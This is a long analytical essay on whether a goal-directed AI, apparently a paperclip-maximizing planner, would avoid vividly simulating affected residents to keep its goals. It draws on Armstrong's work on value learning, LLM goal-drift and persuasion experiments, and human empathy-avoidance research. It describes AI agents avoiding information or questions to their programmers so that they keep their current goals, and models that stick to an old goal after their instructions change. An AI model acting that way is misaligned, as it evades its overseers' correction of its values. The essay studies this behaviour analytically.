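An agent undecided between making cakes and causing deaths will not ask its programmers which to value if it judges its later acts by its present values. If it uses its later values instead, it will ask, provided it cannot predict the answer. But if it has already worked out that the programmers will say "cake", it expects more utility from not asking and causing the deaths. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. When cakes are the easier option, the agent would sacrifice some utility to be told "cake".

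This is a formal model of the behavior the avoidance argument predicts. Suppose an AI is undecided between paperclips and the residents' welfare, and knows that simulating the residents would persuade it to value their welfare. If paperclips are easier to produce, it has a reason not to run the simulation, but if welfare is easier to produce, it has a reason to run it even when it doesn't need the forecast.

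Armstrong's remedy is to require that the agent cannot shift its own values in a direction it can predict. For every action *a* and every possible utility function *u*:

E[P(*u* is correct) after *a*] = P(*u* is correct) now

This resembles London and Mohseni's condition that an agent's present valuation should equal the average of its later ones. Armstrong shows that this condition isn't enough. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are the right thing to produce. It can produce three of one or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is harder to make. It expects to hear that the harder one is right. Hearing this would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1, although it wouldn't make either cakes or deaths more likely to be right overall. The equation must therefore also hold given any particular fact, such as that cakes are hard to make.

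An agent that met this stronger condition would have no reason to avoid the simulation. If it knew that simulating the residents would convince it to value their welfare, it would already be convinced. But Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent, and he thought the condition might be too strict to be useful.

He also describes an agent that is indifferent to approved changes in its values. When it switches from utility function *u* to utility function *v*, the design replaces its score with:

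*v* − E(*v* | the change happens) + E(*u* | the change fails) + a constant

The design includes a tiny chance that the change will fail, so that the agent has something to compare the change with. Suppose the paperclip system expects to score 100 by its present goal if the change fails and 150 by its new goal if the change happens. Its expected score after the change is 150 − 150 + 100 = 100, so it has no reason to seek or prevent the change.

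This indifference leads to odd behavior. If the system could make 10 paperclips today or 20 next month, it would wait, even if it knew that a simulation tonight would make it stop caring about paperclips, and so it would make none. It would also give up almost anything it would later value for a tiny gain by its present goal. But it would not avoid a simulation to protect its goal, as long as its designers had set it up to accept the resulting change.

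### A language model's weights and context

A language model's *weights* are the numbers set during training, and they normally stay the same while people use the model. Its *context* is the text it is working from, including the conversation so far, its own earlier output, and usually a system prompt in which the operator describes the model's task.

A language model asked to imagine the man with asthma might write a page about his night. The page becomes part of the context and can influence everything the model writes afterwards, but it doesn't change the weights. If the operator starts a new conversation without the page, the page stops influencing the model, unless the system saved it to a memory file or the developer later trains the model on the transcript.

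The Humean argument is harder to apply to a language model. The planner keeps the description of the man and the instruction to make paperclips in different parts of the system, whereas a language model receives both as text in the same context and processes them with the same network. Training can teach a model to give the system prompt priority, but nothing in the design prevents a vivid description from weakening the prompt's influence.

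Some of a model's values are in its weights, though. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the models' values with those of about 95,000 people. Each model's answers varied around a stable center. They attribute a model's expressed values to its weights, its context and its reasoning before it answers. They found that prompts or step-by-step reasoning could shift some values, while others changed only with further training.

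A vivid simulation could therefore change how a language model behaves in one conversation without changing what it learned in training. That would usually count as a temporary change in motivation. But operators often assign a goal only in the system prompt, so that goal exists only in the context. If an agent runs for months without clearing its context, a change to the context could last as long as the agent does.

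### Goal drift in a simulated trading firm

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) tested how well language models keep an assigned goal. Four models released in 2024 each managed a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told each model either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions, and the stocks were designed so that it could not do both. Over 30 trading quarters, news stories and emails from stakeholders pushed the model towards the other goal without directly telling it to switch.

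They measured drift as the drop, under the pressure, in the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, scored 0.2. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 for models told to maximize profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 for models told to minimize emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt said that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other one completely.

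While designing the experiment, Arike and colleagues noticed that emails bluntly demanding a change of strategy worked less well than emails appealing to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by describing how the change could help pension funds. Such appeals may have worked by drawing on values the models already had from training. If a vivid account of the residents influenced a model in the same way, it would activate an existing value rather than create one.

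In another version, the models had to reduce emissions but first maximize profits for a while as a means to that end. The longer they did this, the worse most of them were at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of maximizing profits, and when asked its goal, it usually described a mixture of the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest condition it often failed to sell the ones it already had.

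To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues emptied the models' contexts after the profit phase, leaving only the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift then stopped increasing with the length of the profit phase. It had therefore come from the context, which contained many examples of the model pursuing profit. Replacing the models' earlier responses with random text also produced drift, which suggests that the models were partly copying patterns, although most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

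Goal drift may not be a change in an AI's goals. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. A model that keeps buying profitable stocks may have lost track of why it was buying them. The paperclip system could likewise spend so long predicting the residents' reactions that it kept trying to please them after that stopped helping production.

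Newer models drifted less on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that every model tested except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. But when some of these models took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted, and could see its transcript, they drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

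Menon and colleagues also had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Their own past behavior filled the context and seems to have outweighed one edited instruction. The argument for goal-content integrity also predicts that they would keep their old goal, but a foreseen threat to that goal was probably not the reason they did. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting was much better at switching.

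One of their experiments is more like the factory case. It put models in charge of an emergency room queue and told them to see insured patients first. Messages from administrators pushed them to treat the sickest patients first instead, and each critical patient had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Inheriting a drifted transcript had a very different effect here than in the trading firm, so results from one setting may not predict much about the other.

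### Persuasion, stories and role-play

Other experiments test moral opinions, which are closer to what a vivid simulation might change. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and risky requests, had another model argue with them for ten rounds, and then asked again. Some persuaders used facts, and others used empathy, encouraging the model to take someone else's perspective.

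| Model | Changed its stated position after a debate | After persuasion with facts | After persuasion with empathy | Changed its action after persuasion with empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 65.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 38.3% | 21.7% |

Empathy worked slightly better than facts with two models, equally well with one and worse with GPT-5. It should have worked clearly better if vividly taking someone's perspective especially influenced these models. Some of the changes may also be ordinary inconsistency. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked two leading models each question in a subjective task five times, and both answered more than half of the questions inconsistently.

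Geng and colleagues also had models read long political texts, and Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions. When the researchers hid the sentences most relevant to a question, the shifts did not consistently shrink. The general slant of a text seems to have mattered more than its particular facts, which counts against the claim that models only take in information. But a model that picks up the slant of a text may be imitating its author, and the researchers did not test how long the changes lasted.

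Stories can also affect a model's advice. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) compared models' advice with and without a bleak story before the user's request, such as an account of students who were bullied for years and got no help. The stories made the models' moral reasoning worse, mostly in ambiguous cases, and first-person stories had a stronger effect. This is some of the best evidence that vividness matters for language models. It also shows that vivid material about suffering does not reliably make a model more caring.

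In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models while each played hundreds of characters. They found a direction in that activity that measured how far a model was from its usual role as a helpful assistant. They also ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant role when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Messages that asked a model to describe what an experience was like, write in a particular voice or respond to someone's distress tended to move it away from the role.

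These resemble the requests an operator would make to get a vivid simulation of the man with asthma. But the shift seemed to depend mostly on the latest message. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next response was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last response. A practical question after an emotional one would probably bring the model most of the way back to assistant-like behavior. Lu and colleagues also limited the shift by adjusting the model's activity as it ran, which reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without changing any weights.

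Longer-running agents can lose a role even when its description is still in the context. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to play a character called Paul. When the software failed to supply the instructions that normally kept it in character, the agent reverted to a default assistant and treated Paul as someone else, although the conversation still contained information about him. A model can evidently represent a person without taking their point of view. If the paperclip system could do this with the residents, it might predict them in detail while keeping its own goal.

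Other models drift even without a user. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that LLaMA-2-70B moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. An AI that simulated a long conversation between residents might drift similarly, even if no resident was trying to persuade it.

### Longer reasoning

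A model might change its values if it thought for longer. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning turned on and off, using the same weights both times. Turning reasoning on changed 1% to 9% of their verdicts. It more often changed the ethical theory they said they were using, in 9% to 19% of cases.

Even these small differences may overstate the effect of reasoning, because repeated runs in the same mode also gave different verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. However, the models reasoned only briefly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 tokens, roughly a couple of sentences, and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. The experiment suggests that a little reasoning usually doesn't change a model's moral verdicts, but it didn't test whether hours of vividly imagining other people's lives would.

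### Changes that reach the weights

None of these experiments on drift, persuasion or role-play changed the models' weights. A simulation could change them if a developer used it as training data. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) studied this kind of change by further training two small models on pairs of texts about compassion, to see which features of the language changed their reasoning about animal welfare. Its title suggests that stating a value may affect a model's weights more than describing a scene. If so, a page saying that residents' health matters would be more likely to change a model's values than a page about one man's sleepless night.

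Training could also make a brief effect permanent. Suppose a language model runs the factory and is kinder to the residents for an hour after each simulation. If the developer later trains it to imitate its own conduct during those hours, it may become kinder even when it has not simulated anyone. The simulation would then have led to a lasting change, but only because the developer trained the model on that conduct.

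### Whether any model declines to imagine

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model will protect its goals by declining to imagine something. The drift experiments don't test this, because the models couldn't choose what they read and nobody told them it might change their goals. Jaipersaud and Creager gave a model a choice between losing its goal and doing harm, but no choice over what it thought about.

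A refusal alone would not be good evidence that a model is protecting its goals, because developers train models to turn down many disturbing requests. A better test might tell a model triaging patients in the emergency room to treat insured patients first. The model could choose between a table of patients' symptoms and first-person accounts that would help it better predict who would get worse. Experimenters would warn it in some runs that models that read the accounts often stop putting insured patients first, and in others that reading them would cause an equally harmful delay. If the model avoided the accounts much more often after the warning about its goal, general caution or a dislike of upsetting material would not easily explain the difference.

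## Whether vivid imagining changes what people ultimately want

People who vividly imagine someone's suffering often want to help, and experiments suggest they want this at least partly for the sufferer's sake. A few studies also found changed attitudes weeks or months later. There is much less evidence that imagining changes people's final goals, because most researchers measured feelings, opinions or a single act of help soon afterwards.

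### Helping when it is easy to leave

The psychologist Daniel Batson wanted to know whether people who feel empathy help others for the others' sake or to end their own distress. People who only want to end their own distress can do so by helping or by leaving, and will often leave if that is easier. But if they want the sufferer to be better off, leaving doesn't achieve that. Batson and his colleagues therefore varied how easy it was to leave.

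In an experiment published in 1981, 44 female students each watched a woman called Elaine receive what looked like painful electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape. After two of the ten rounds, the experimenter asked the student if she would take Elaine's place. Some students had agreed to watch only two rounds and could then leave, while others would have to watch the rest. To vary empathy, the researchers told each student that Elaine's interests and values were very similar to her own or very different.

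In 1982, Miho Toi and Batson directly varied whether students imagined another person's feelings. The students heard a radio interview with Carol, who had broken both legs in a car accident and fallen behind in their psychology course. Before the interview, the researchers told some students to imagine how Carol felt and others to listen objectively. Afterward, they asked each student to go through the lecture notes with her. Some students expected to see Carol in class the next week, so refusing might be awkward, while others believed she would be studying at home.

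| Experiment and group | Helped when it was easy to leave | Helped when it was hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine, unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine, like the student | 91% | 82% |
| Carol, student listened objectively | 33% | 76% |
| Carol, student imagined her feelings | 71% | 81% |

Students with little empathy were much less likely to help if they could easily leave. Those with more empathy usually helped either way. Batson concluded that their ultimate aim was to benefit Elaine or Carol, and that any relief they felt was a side effect.

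### Selfish explanations

Leaving the room may not end a person's distress. Persson and Savulescu (2017) point out in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* that someone who cannot relieve another's pain may move out of sight of the sufferer, because empathy then tends to subside. But a student who has pictured Carol's life in detail might expect to keep picturing it at home. Only helping would then relieve her distress, so she would help in both conditions for a selfish reason.

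Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested this explanation in 2009 by leading some participants to expect they would soon forget the appeal for help. Participants who had imagined the other person's feelings still tended to help, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to get rid of an unpleasant memory.

Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help others in order to feel better themselves. Students in one of their experiments helped less if they believed that a drug was temporarily keeping their mood from changing. Batson's group responded with experiments in which students with high empathy still helped when they expected something else to cheer them up soon. Cialdini later suggested that people who take another's perspective begin to see the other person as part of themselves, so helping is not selfless.

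*Emotion regulation of others' positive and negative emotions* describes a study by Batson, Early and Salvarani in which imagining oneself in a needy person's situation caused more personal distress than imagining that person's feelings, though both increased empathy. A selfish explanation for helping is therefore more plausible for someone who imagines herself in the situation than for someone who imagines how the other person feels.

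Batson's interpretation has held up fairly well, although no experiment can exclude every selfish motive. The concern for others it describes may be weak. Malbois (2022), in *What is Sympathy?*, notes that sympathetic people tend to help even when they could easily escape the situation, as long as helping doesn't demand too much of them. They could still want the other person's welfare for its own sake, since people have many final goals and one can outweigh another.

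But a motive can be ultimate without being new. Before the interview, no student could have wanted Carol to pass the course, because none of them had heard of her. But many probably already wanted people in trouble to get help, and the interview told them about one. Malbois reports that Batson thinks people must value someone's welfare before they can feel sympathy for them. A 1995 paper by Batson's group has the subtitle "Learning that we value the other's welfare", which seems to describe people discovering a goal they already had. If imagining Carol only revealed or applied a concern the students already had, these experiments do not show that imagining could give a new final goal to a system without that concern.

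### Attitudes weeks and months later

In *Empathy and Attitudes*, Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997) tested whether empathy for one person would change attitudes towards a whole group. In each of three experiments, students heard an interview or appeal after being told either to imagine the speaker's feelings or to stay objective. All the speakers were fictitious.

In the first experiment, 96 women learned about Julie, a young woman with AIDS, and then answered questions about either people with AIDS or young women with AIDS. Scores ran from 1 to 9, with higher scores meaning more positive attitudes. Women who imagined Julie's feelings averaged 6.93, compared with 6.41 for those who stayed objective. In the second experiment, 46 students heard a homeless man called Harold. Those who imagined his feelings averaged 6.75 for attitudes towards homeless people, compared with 5.94 for those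 who stayed objective.

Imagining Julie's feelings did not always lead to higher ratings. Among women who learned at the end that Julie had caught the virus through unprotected sex, those who had imagined her feelings then rated young women with AIDS slightly lower than those who had not, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Batson and colleagues suggest that women who might have taken the same risk felt threatened by the story and distanced themselves from Julie.

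The third experiment is the most relevant to lasting change. Sixty students heard James Stevens describe how he had shot a neighbor after a long feud. In the laboratory, those who imagined his feelings had only slightly more positive attitudes towards convicted murderers than the other students, averaging 4.48 against 4.20, and the difference was not statistically significant. One to two weeks later, a woman telephoned all 60, saying she was doing a survey on prison reform for a class. None of them seemed to connect the call with the experiment. On a rescaled version of her questions, those who had imagined Stevens's feelings averaged 5.42 and the others 4.68.

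The experimenters told the students at the end of the laboratory session that the interview was fictitious. The difference appeared later, when the students knew that James did not exist, so they could not simply have been relying on what they believed about him. But they may still have believed that real murderers resemble him, or that long sentences are harsher than they had thought. The telephone questions covered prison cells, education and prisoners' privileges as well as feelings, and a student could change her mind about these without changing what she wanted for its own sake.

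Batson and colleagues think the effect was larger after a delay because the students resisted the influence in the laboratory, where they were aware of it, and it showed through later "with their guard down". If so, the students protected their attitudes only while they were aware of the influence. However, the researchers did not test this explanation, and the later questions differed from those asked in the laboratory. The published figures imply a later difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, but with only 30 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1.

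Batson and colleagues describe a study by Clore and Jeffrey, *Emotional Role Playing, Attitude Change, and Attraction Toward a Disabled Person* (1972), in which some participants spent an hour traveling around a campus in a wheelchair and others watched someone do it. Both groups had more positive attitudes towards disabled people immediately afterwards, and again four months later on a test that disguised its purpose.

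A passing emotion wouldn't last four months. But an hour in a wheelchair also teaches someone where the steps are, how heavy the doors are and how people stare. Clore and Jeffrey credited empathy, while Batson and colleagues accept that what participants learned could explain the result. The people who only watched could have learned much of this information too. A participant who had always wanted disabled students to be able to get to class might have discovered that they often couldn't, without any change in her final goal.

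### How much imagining adds

The largest relevant meta-analysis suggests that people don't need instructions to empathize. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) collected 177 comparisons from 85 papers in which people learned about someone in distress and then rated their own empathic concern. People told to imagine the other person's feelings reported 0.68 standard deviations more concern than people told to stay objective, but only 0.08 more than people given no instructions, which was not a significant difference. People given no instructions reported 0.45 standard deviations more concern than those told to stay objective.

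Most of the gap therefore seems to come from detachment lowering concern. This matters for the experiments on Carol, Julie and James, which compared imagining with staying objective. Batson and colleagues also questioned 22 women who had not heard Julie's interview, and these women's attitudes were close to those of the objective listeners. This suggests that imagining Julie's feelings improved attitudes, and that objective listening did not make them worse. But if women had listened without any instructions, their attitudes might have changed just as much as those of the women told to imagine.

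In *Good reasons for bad behavior* (2024), reading a story about a fictitious pregnant woman raised average concern for her from about 28 to 42, and writing one raised it from 26 to 42. Writing about something unrelated had little effect. Because the people who did this did not read or write a story about the woman, the experiment shows the effect of engaging with a story about her rather than of trying harder to imagine her feelings, so it does not necessarily conflict with the finding above.

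McAuliffe and colleagues looked only at reported feelings and found signs that published studies exaggerate the difference between imagining and staying objective. Results for attitudes are even less consistent. *Do You See What I See?* (Buonaiuto, 2024) examined why taking another group's perspective sometimes has no effect or increases hostility. Buonaiuto's meta-analysis covered 91 papers and 28,917 people, according to Flinders University's *When will people take the perspective of other group members?*. *When the shoe does not fit* (Kende, 2024) tested a role-playing book in Hungary whose hero is a Roma teenager. The book reduced prejudice in readers already inclined to take other people's perspectives and increased it in those who weren't, but a second study found no effect.

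Some results outside the laboratory look better. *What reduces prejudice in the real world?* combined field experiments on 7,522 people and found that anti-prejudice programs improved attitudes by 0.37 standard deviations on average. Programs based on perspective-taking may have done better than those based on contact between groups. But *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2024) considered only contact experiments with main measures registered in advance, and found an average effect of about 0.05. Contact changed attitudes towards the people met more than attitudes towards their group. If studies of imagining have similar reporting problems, the true effects of imagining may also be much smaller than the published ones.

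Virtual reality should be a good test of vividness, because it can put someone inside a scene. *All it takes is empathy* (Chen and Ibasco, 2023) describes a decade of research suggesting that virtual reality can reduce bias against other groups, through both feeling and understanding. In a 2018 study by Fernanda Herrera and colleagues, some participants experienced losing their home in virtual reality, while others read a similar story and imagined it. Afterwards, 82% of the first group and 67% of the second signed a petition for affordable housing. The virtual-reality group also had more positive attitudes towards homeless people over the next eight weeks.

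However, a 2021 meta-analysis of 43 studies by Alison Jane Martingano and colleagues found that virtual reality was no better at increasing empathy than cheaper methods such as reading and imagining. Virtual reality made people feel more for others but did not help them understand what others thought or felt. The same result would be bad for an agent like the paperclip system, which wants the understanding and is trying to avoid the feeling.

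Brendan Gaesser and Daniel Schacter found in 2014 that people who imagined helping someone in need said they were more willing to help, especially if the imagined scene was vivid. They may have become more willing because they saw how to help, which would be a change in means rather than in what they ultimately want.

### Imagining against one's settled aims

Cravings show that imagining something can strengthen people's urge for it without changing what they want overall. Stephen Tiffany and David Drobes found in 1990 that smokers felt stronger urges to smoke after imagining scenes about wanting a cigarette than after imagining neutral ones. David Kavanagh, Jackie Andrade and Jon May proposed in 2005 that a passing thought about a drink or a cigarette becomes a craving when the person builds it into a vivid image. In their theory, the image is briefly pleasant but then makes the person more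 aware of what is missing. Tasks that require picturing something else can weaken food cravings, which fits the theory.

If a smoker who is trying to quit pictures the first cigarette of the day, she may crave it for ten minutes. She usually still wants to quit, and would be glad if someone hid the packet. Her final goals seem unchanged, but smoking that one cigarette might undo a month of effort.

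Imagining something more often doesn't always make people want it more. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2010 that people who imagined eating 30 M&M's, one after another, then ate fewer real ones than people who had imagined eating three. In a similar test with cheese, repeated imagining made people less willing to work for it, but they said they liked it as much as before. These results also support Piper's objection to Brandt's test for rational desires, since repeated imagining weakened a desire without supplying new facts.

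Empathy, like a craving, can lead people to act against principles they still hold. Loewenstein and Small, in *The Scarecrow and the Tin Man*, describe sympathy as easily aroused and quickly forgotten, and contrast it with slower deliberation about who most deserves help. They cite experiments by Batson's group in which empathy for one person led participants to favor that person unfairly over others. In one of these, from 1995, 73% of participants who had imagined a sick child's feelings moved her up a waiting list, ahead of children in greater need, compared with 33% of those who had stayed objective. In a companion experiment, people who favored the person they felt for still agreed that this was less fair and less moral.

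Caring more about someone can lead people to want a different outcome for them. In *Empathy affects tradeoffs between life's quality and duration*, participants read about people who were suffering and in danger of dying. Those who took the sufferer's perspective felt more empathy and had less desire to save the person's life than those who imagined the events from a distance. Both groups may have wanted what was best for the sufferer, and taking the sufferer's perspective may have changed people's view of whether that meant a longer life or an end to the pain.

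### What these studies can detect

A simulation might change an agent's beliefs (including beliefs about its own goals), the means it chooses, its temporary motivation or its final goals. Most of these studies can distinguish only some of these four changes.

| Kind of study | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Helping when it is easy to leave | Whether people help for the other person's sake | Whether that motive is new, and whether it lasts |
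| Feelings or willingness to help right after imagining | A temporary change in motivation | Whether anything remains after the feeling fades |
| Attitudes weeks or months later | A change that outlasts the feeling | Whether beliefs, views about means or final goals changed |
| Cravings and unfair favors | A motive that conflicts with a settled aim | Whether repeated episodes would eventually change the aim |

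To show a change in final goals, an experiment would need to combine several of these features. It could give two groups the same facts about homeless people, have only one group imagine those people's lives, and wait several months. Each participant would then get a private chance to give up something valuable for a homeless person. If the groups still believed the same things but the imaginers gave more, a likely explanation would be that imagining had changed what they wanted for its own sake. Researchers would also need to know what participants cared about beforehand, to rule out goal discovery. The experiment on attitudes to murderers and the wheelchair study come closest, but neither asked participants to give anything up or checked that the groups had the same beliefs.

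The direct evidence that vivid imagining changes people's final goals is thin, but suggestive enough that an agent built like a person shouldn't assume its goals are safe. It is uncertain whether an AI is built like a person in this respect. Persson and Savulescu think that imagining another's pain moves people because the imagined pain resembles pain they have felt and wanted to stop. They also point out that people born unable to feel pain cannot empathize with others' pain. An AI that had never been in any state it wanted to end for its own sake might represent the asthmatic man's distress in great detail but have nothing that would turn this into concern for him.

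The size of the change matters too. In the factory example, a changed goal cut production from 110 million paperclips to 20 million, but the people in these studies mostly shifted only a little. Attitudes toward murderers, for example, shifted by an average of 0.74 points on a nine-point scale, though an average can hide large changes in a few people. Suppose that simulating the residents would lead the paperclip system to care about them only enough to fit filters, reducing output by 2 million paperclips per factory. If it planned a single factory, it should run the simulation even if this change were certain, because it would still make 108 million paperclips instead of 100 million. If it planned 10,000 factories and the simulation improved the forecast for only one, it should run the simulation only if the chance of the change were below 1 in 2,000.

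## Whether people avoid vivid imagining, and why

People sometimes avoid imagining another person's suffering because they expect it to make them want to help. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which people chose how moving an appeal to hear. But people also avoid such imagining when it threatens nothing they care about, often because it is hard work, so avoidance alone is weak evidence that someone is protecting a goal.

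### Choosing a less moving appeal

Shaw, Batson and Todd (1994), in *Empathy Avoidance*, offered participants a choice between two versions of a homeless man's appeal for help, only one of which was likely to arouse empathy. Some participants knew they would soon have a chance to help him and that helping would be very demanding. Others expected the chance but thought helping would be undemanding, and the rest did not know they would have the chance. As predicted, the first group chose the empathy-arousing version less often than either of the other groups.

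Someone might avoid such an appeal for at least four reasons, and each predicts that the avoidance will stop under different conditions.

| Reason for avoiding | What the person wants to escape | When the avoidance should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | The mental work of imagining | When imagining is as easy as the alternative |
| Distress | Sadness, anxiety or guilt | When the scene is happy and gives no cause for guilt |
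| Material cost | Giving up money or time | When helping is cheap or impossible |
| Protecting an aim | Losing an aim or acting against it | When imagining could not change what the person wants or does |

The moving version was just as sad, and took just as much effort to hear, whether helping required a small or a large sacrifice, so neither sadness nor effort explains the difference between the groups. The size of the sacrifice mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a listener who was sure the appeal wouldn't move her could have heard it and then refused to help. Participants probably expected that after hearing it they would either give up time or money they would rather keep, or refuse and feel guilty.

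Writing for the National Humanities Center in 2009, Batson described empathy avoidance as a selfish motive to avoid both concern for someone and the altruistic motivation it produces. If he is right, these participants predicted that a vivid account would change their behavior in a way they didn't currently want, so they chose a plainer one. According to the avoidance argument, the paperclip system would do much the same. The participants still heard the man's appeal, just as the system could still read the residents' complaints.

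But participants who expected no request for help chose the moving version more often than those who expected a demanding one, which fits the argument badly. If the moving version might make someone care about homeless people permanently, it could lead her to give up time and money for years, even if nobody was about to ask her for help that day. Participants who expected no request should therefore have been wary too. The difference between the groups suggests that people were guarding against a strong feeling just before a demanding request, and did not think their final goals were at risk.

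### Avoiding empathy when nobody asks for help

Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, in *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), tested whether people avoid empathy when it takes no money or extra time. In their Empathy Selection Task, participants repeatedly choose between two decks and then see a photo of someone, such as a child refugee. If they chose "feel", they try to feel what the child feels and write a sentence about the child's experiences. If they chose "describe", they write a sentence about the child's age and gender. In most of the experiments, they had to wait ten seconds before submitting an answer, which made it harder to save time by choosing the easier deck.

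Across 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants chose the empathy deck only 35% of the time on average, according to Medical Xpress (2019). They avoided it even when the people in the photos were smiling, so a wish to escape sadness cannot be the only reason. A wish to avoid giving money or help is not a plausible reason either, since nobody asked them to donate or help. Participants who found empathy more effortful and unpleasant, or thought they were bad at it, tended to avoid it more.

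Writing about a child's feelings may simply be a harder writing task than noting the child's age, so Cameron and colleagues ran a version in which both decks required three words about an angry person's emotion, but only one required participants to share that emotion. People still avoided empathy. Neuroscience News' *Empathy often avoided because of mental effort* describes two other experiments, in which the researchers told half the participants that they were better than 95% of people at the empathy deck but only average at the other, and told the rest the opposite. Participants who thought they were good at empathy did not avoid it.

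Effort best explains these results, though the evidence is imperfect. Praise may have made the empathy deck more enjoyable without making it easier, and the question about unpleasantness covered stress and insecurity, which are mild forms of distress. Khalid and Dickert (2022), in *Empathy at the Gates*, note that people are more willing to accept the burdens of empathy for their relatives, which fits the idea that people weigh the effort against what they get from it.

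People probably have no aim to protect when they choose not to share the feelings of 40 strangers in photographs, so the task gives a useful baseline. If people choose facts over feelings about two-thirds of the time when their aims are safe, a similar rate in a person or an AI with a goal to protect would not be evidence of goal-guarding. The rate would have to rise with the threat to the goal, as it did in the experiment on the homeless man when helping demanded more.

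Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025), in *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, gave a similar task to 296 Americans, using photos of individuals and groups. Participants chose empathy 34% of the time for individuals but 53% for groups. They also rated each deck.

| Average rating | One person, describing | One person, feeling | Group, describing | Group, feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.46 |
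| Success (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.37 | 3.57 | 3.62 |
| Distress (1 to 7) | 2.00 | 2.51 | 2.21 | 2.59 |

Empathizing with a group was only slightly easier than empathizing with one person. The bigger change was that describing became harder, presumably because a group has more to describe. The extra effort of empathizing, compared with describing, fell from 0.82 points to 0.16, while the extra distress fell only from 0.51 to 0.38, so effort explains the change in people's choices better than distress does. However, participants rated the decks after choosing between them, so they may partly have been justifying their choices. The groups also showed a wider range of emotions than the single people, whose faces were neutral, which may have made the groups more interesting to empathize with.

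Two studies gave the task to people with brain damage. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested patients with damage to the amygdala, which helps people recognize fear. They expected these patients to choose empathy more often than other people, because some people with such damage readily approach strangers and frightening situations. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026), the same group tested patients with damage to a region involved in weighing drawbacks and rewards. These patients are often poor at recognizing emotions, and the researchers expected them to choose empathy less often. Both studies also used a second version of the task, in which participants chose between reporting their own reaction to a picture and imagining another person's.

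| Group | Chose to share a child's feelings | Chose to imagine another person's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala damage (21 patients) | 43% | 37% |
| Comparison group with other brain damage | 39% | 32% |
| Comparison group without brain damage | 52% | 40% |
| Prefrontal damage (13 patients) | 47% | 33% |
| Comparison group with other brain damage | 44% | 33% |
| Comparison group without brain damage | 37% | 31% |

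Neither prediction held. Amygdala damage might have reduced avoidance if fear of distress caused it, but these studies are too small to be strong evidence. The two groups without brain damage chose to share a child's feelings 52% and 37% of the time, a wider gap than between any patient group and its comparison group. The amygdala patients also had damage on only one side of the brain.

The prefrontal patients are more relevant to AI. They showed no sign of being less willing to empathize, although their condition often makes people worse at it. Skill at imagining other people may therefore be separate from willingness to do it, so a system that simulates people very well might still choose not to.

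### Avoiding a request for money

For *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) placed Salvation Army collectors outside one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston over four days in December 2009. In some periods the collectors only rang a bell, and in others they also greeted shoppers and asked them to give.

The spoken request increased both the number of givers and total donations by 45% to 69%. But when a collector who spoke stood at only one door, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went in or out another way. Few people avoided a silent collector.

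Andreoni and colleagues compare these shoppers to people who love chocolate cake but keep away from it. On this view, the shoppers are generous people who know that a request would move them to give, so they limit their giving by avoiding requests. A purely selfish shopper would have no reason to change doors, because she could walk past the collector and keep her money.

Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that they overlooked a third door shoppers were using and had only 16 blocks of time to compare. A later repeat of the experiment also found avoidance, which makes the basic result more believable. A bigger problem for the comparison with vivid imagining is that the collectors' script didn't mention the people the money would help, so shoppers may just have wanted to avoid saying no to someone's face.

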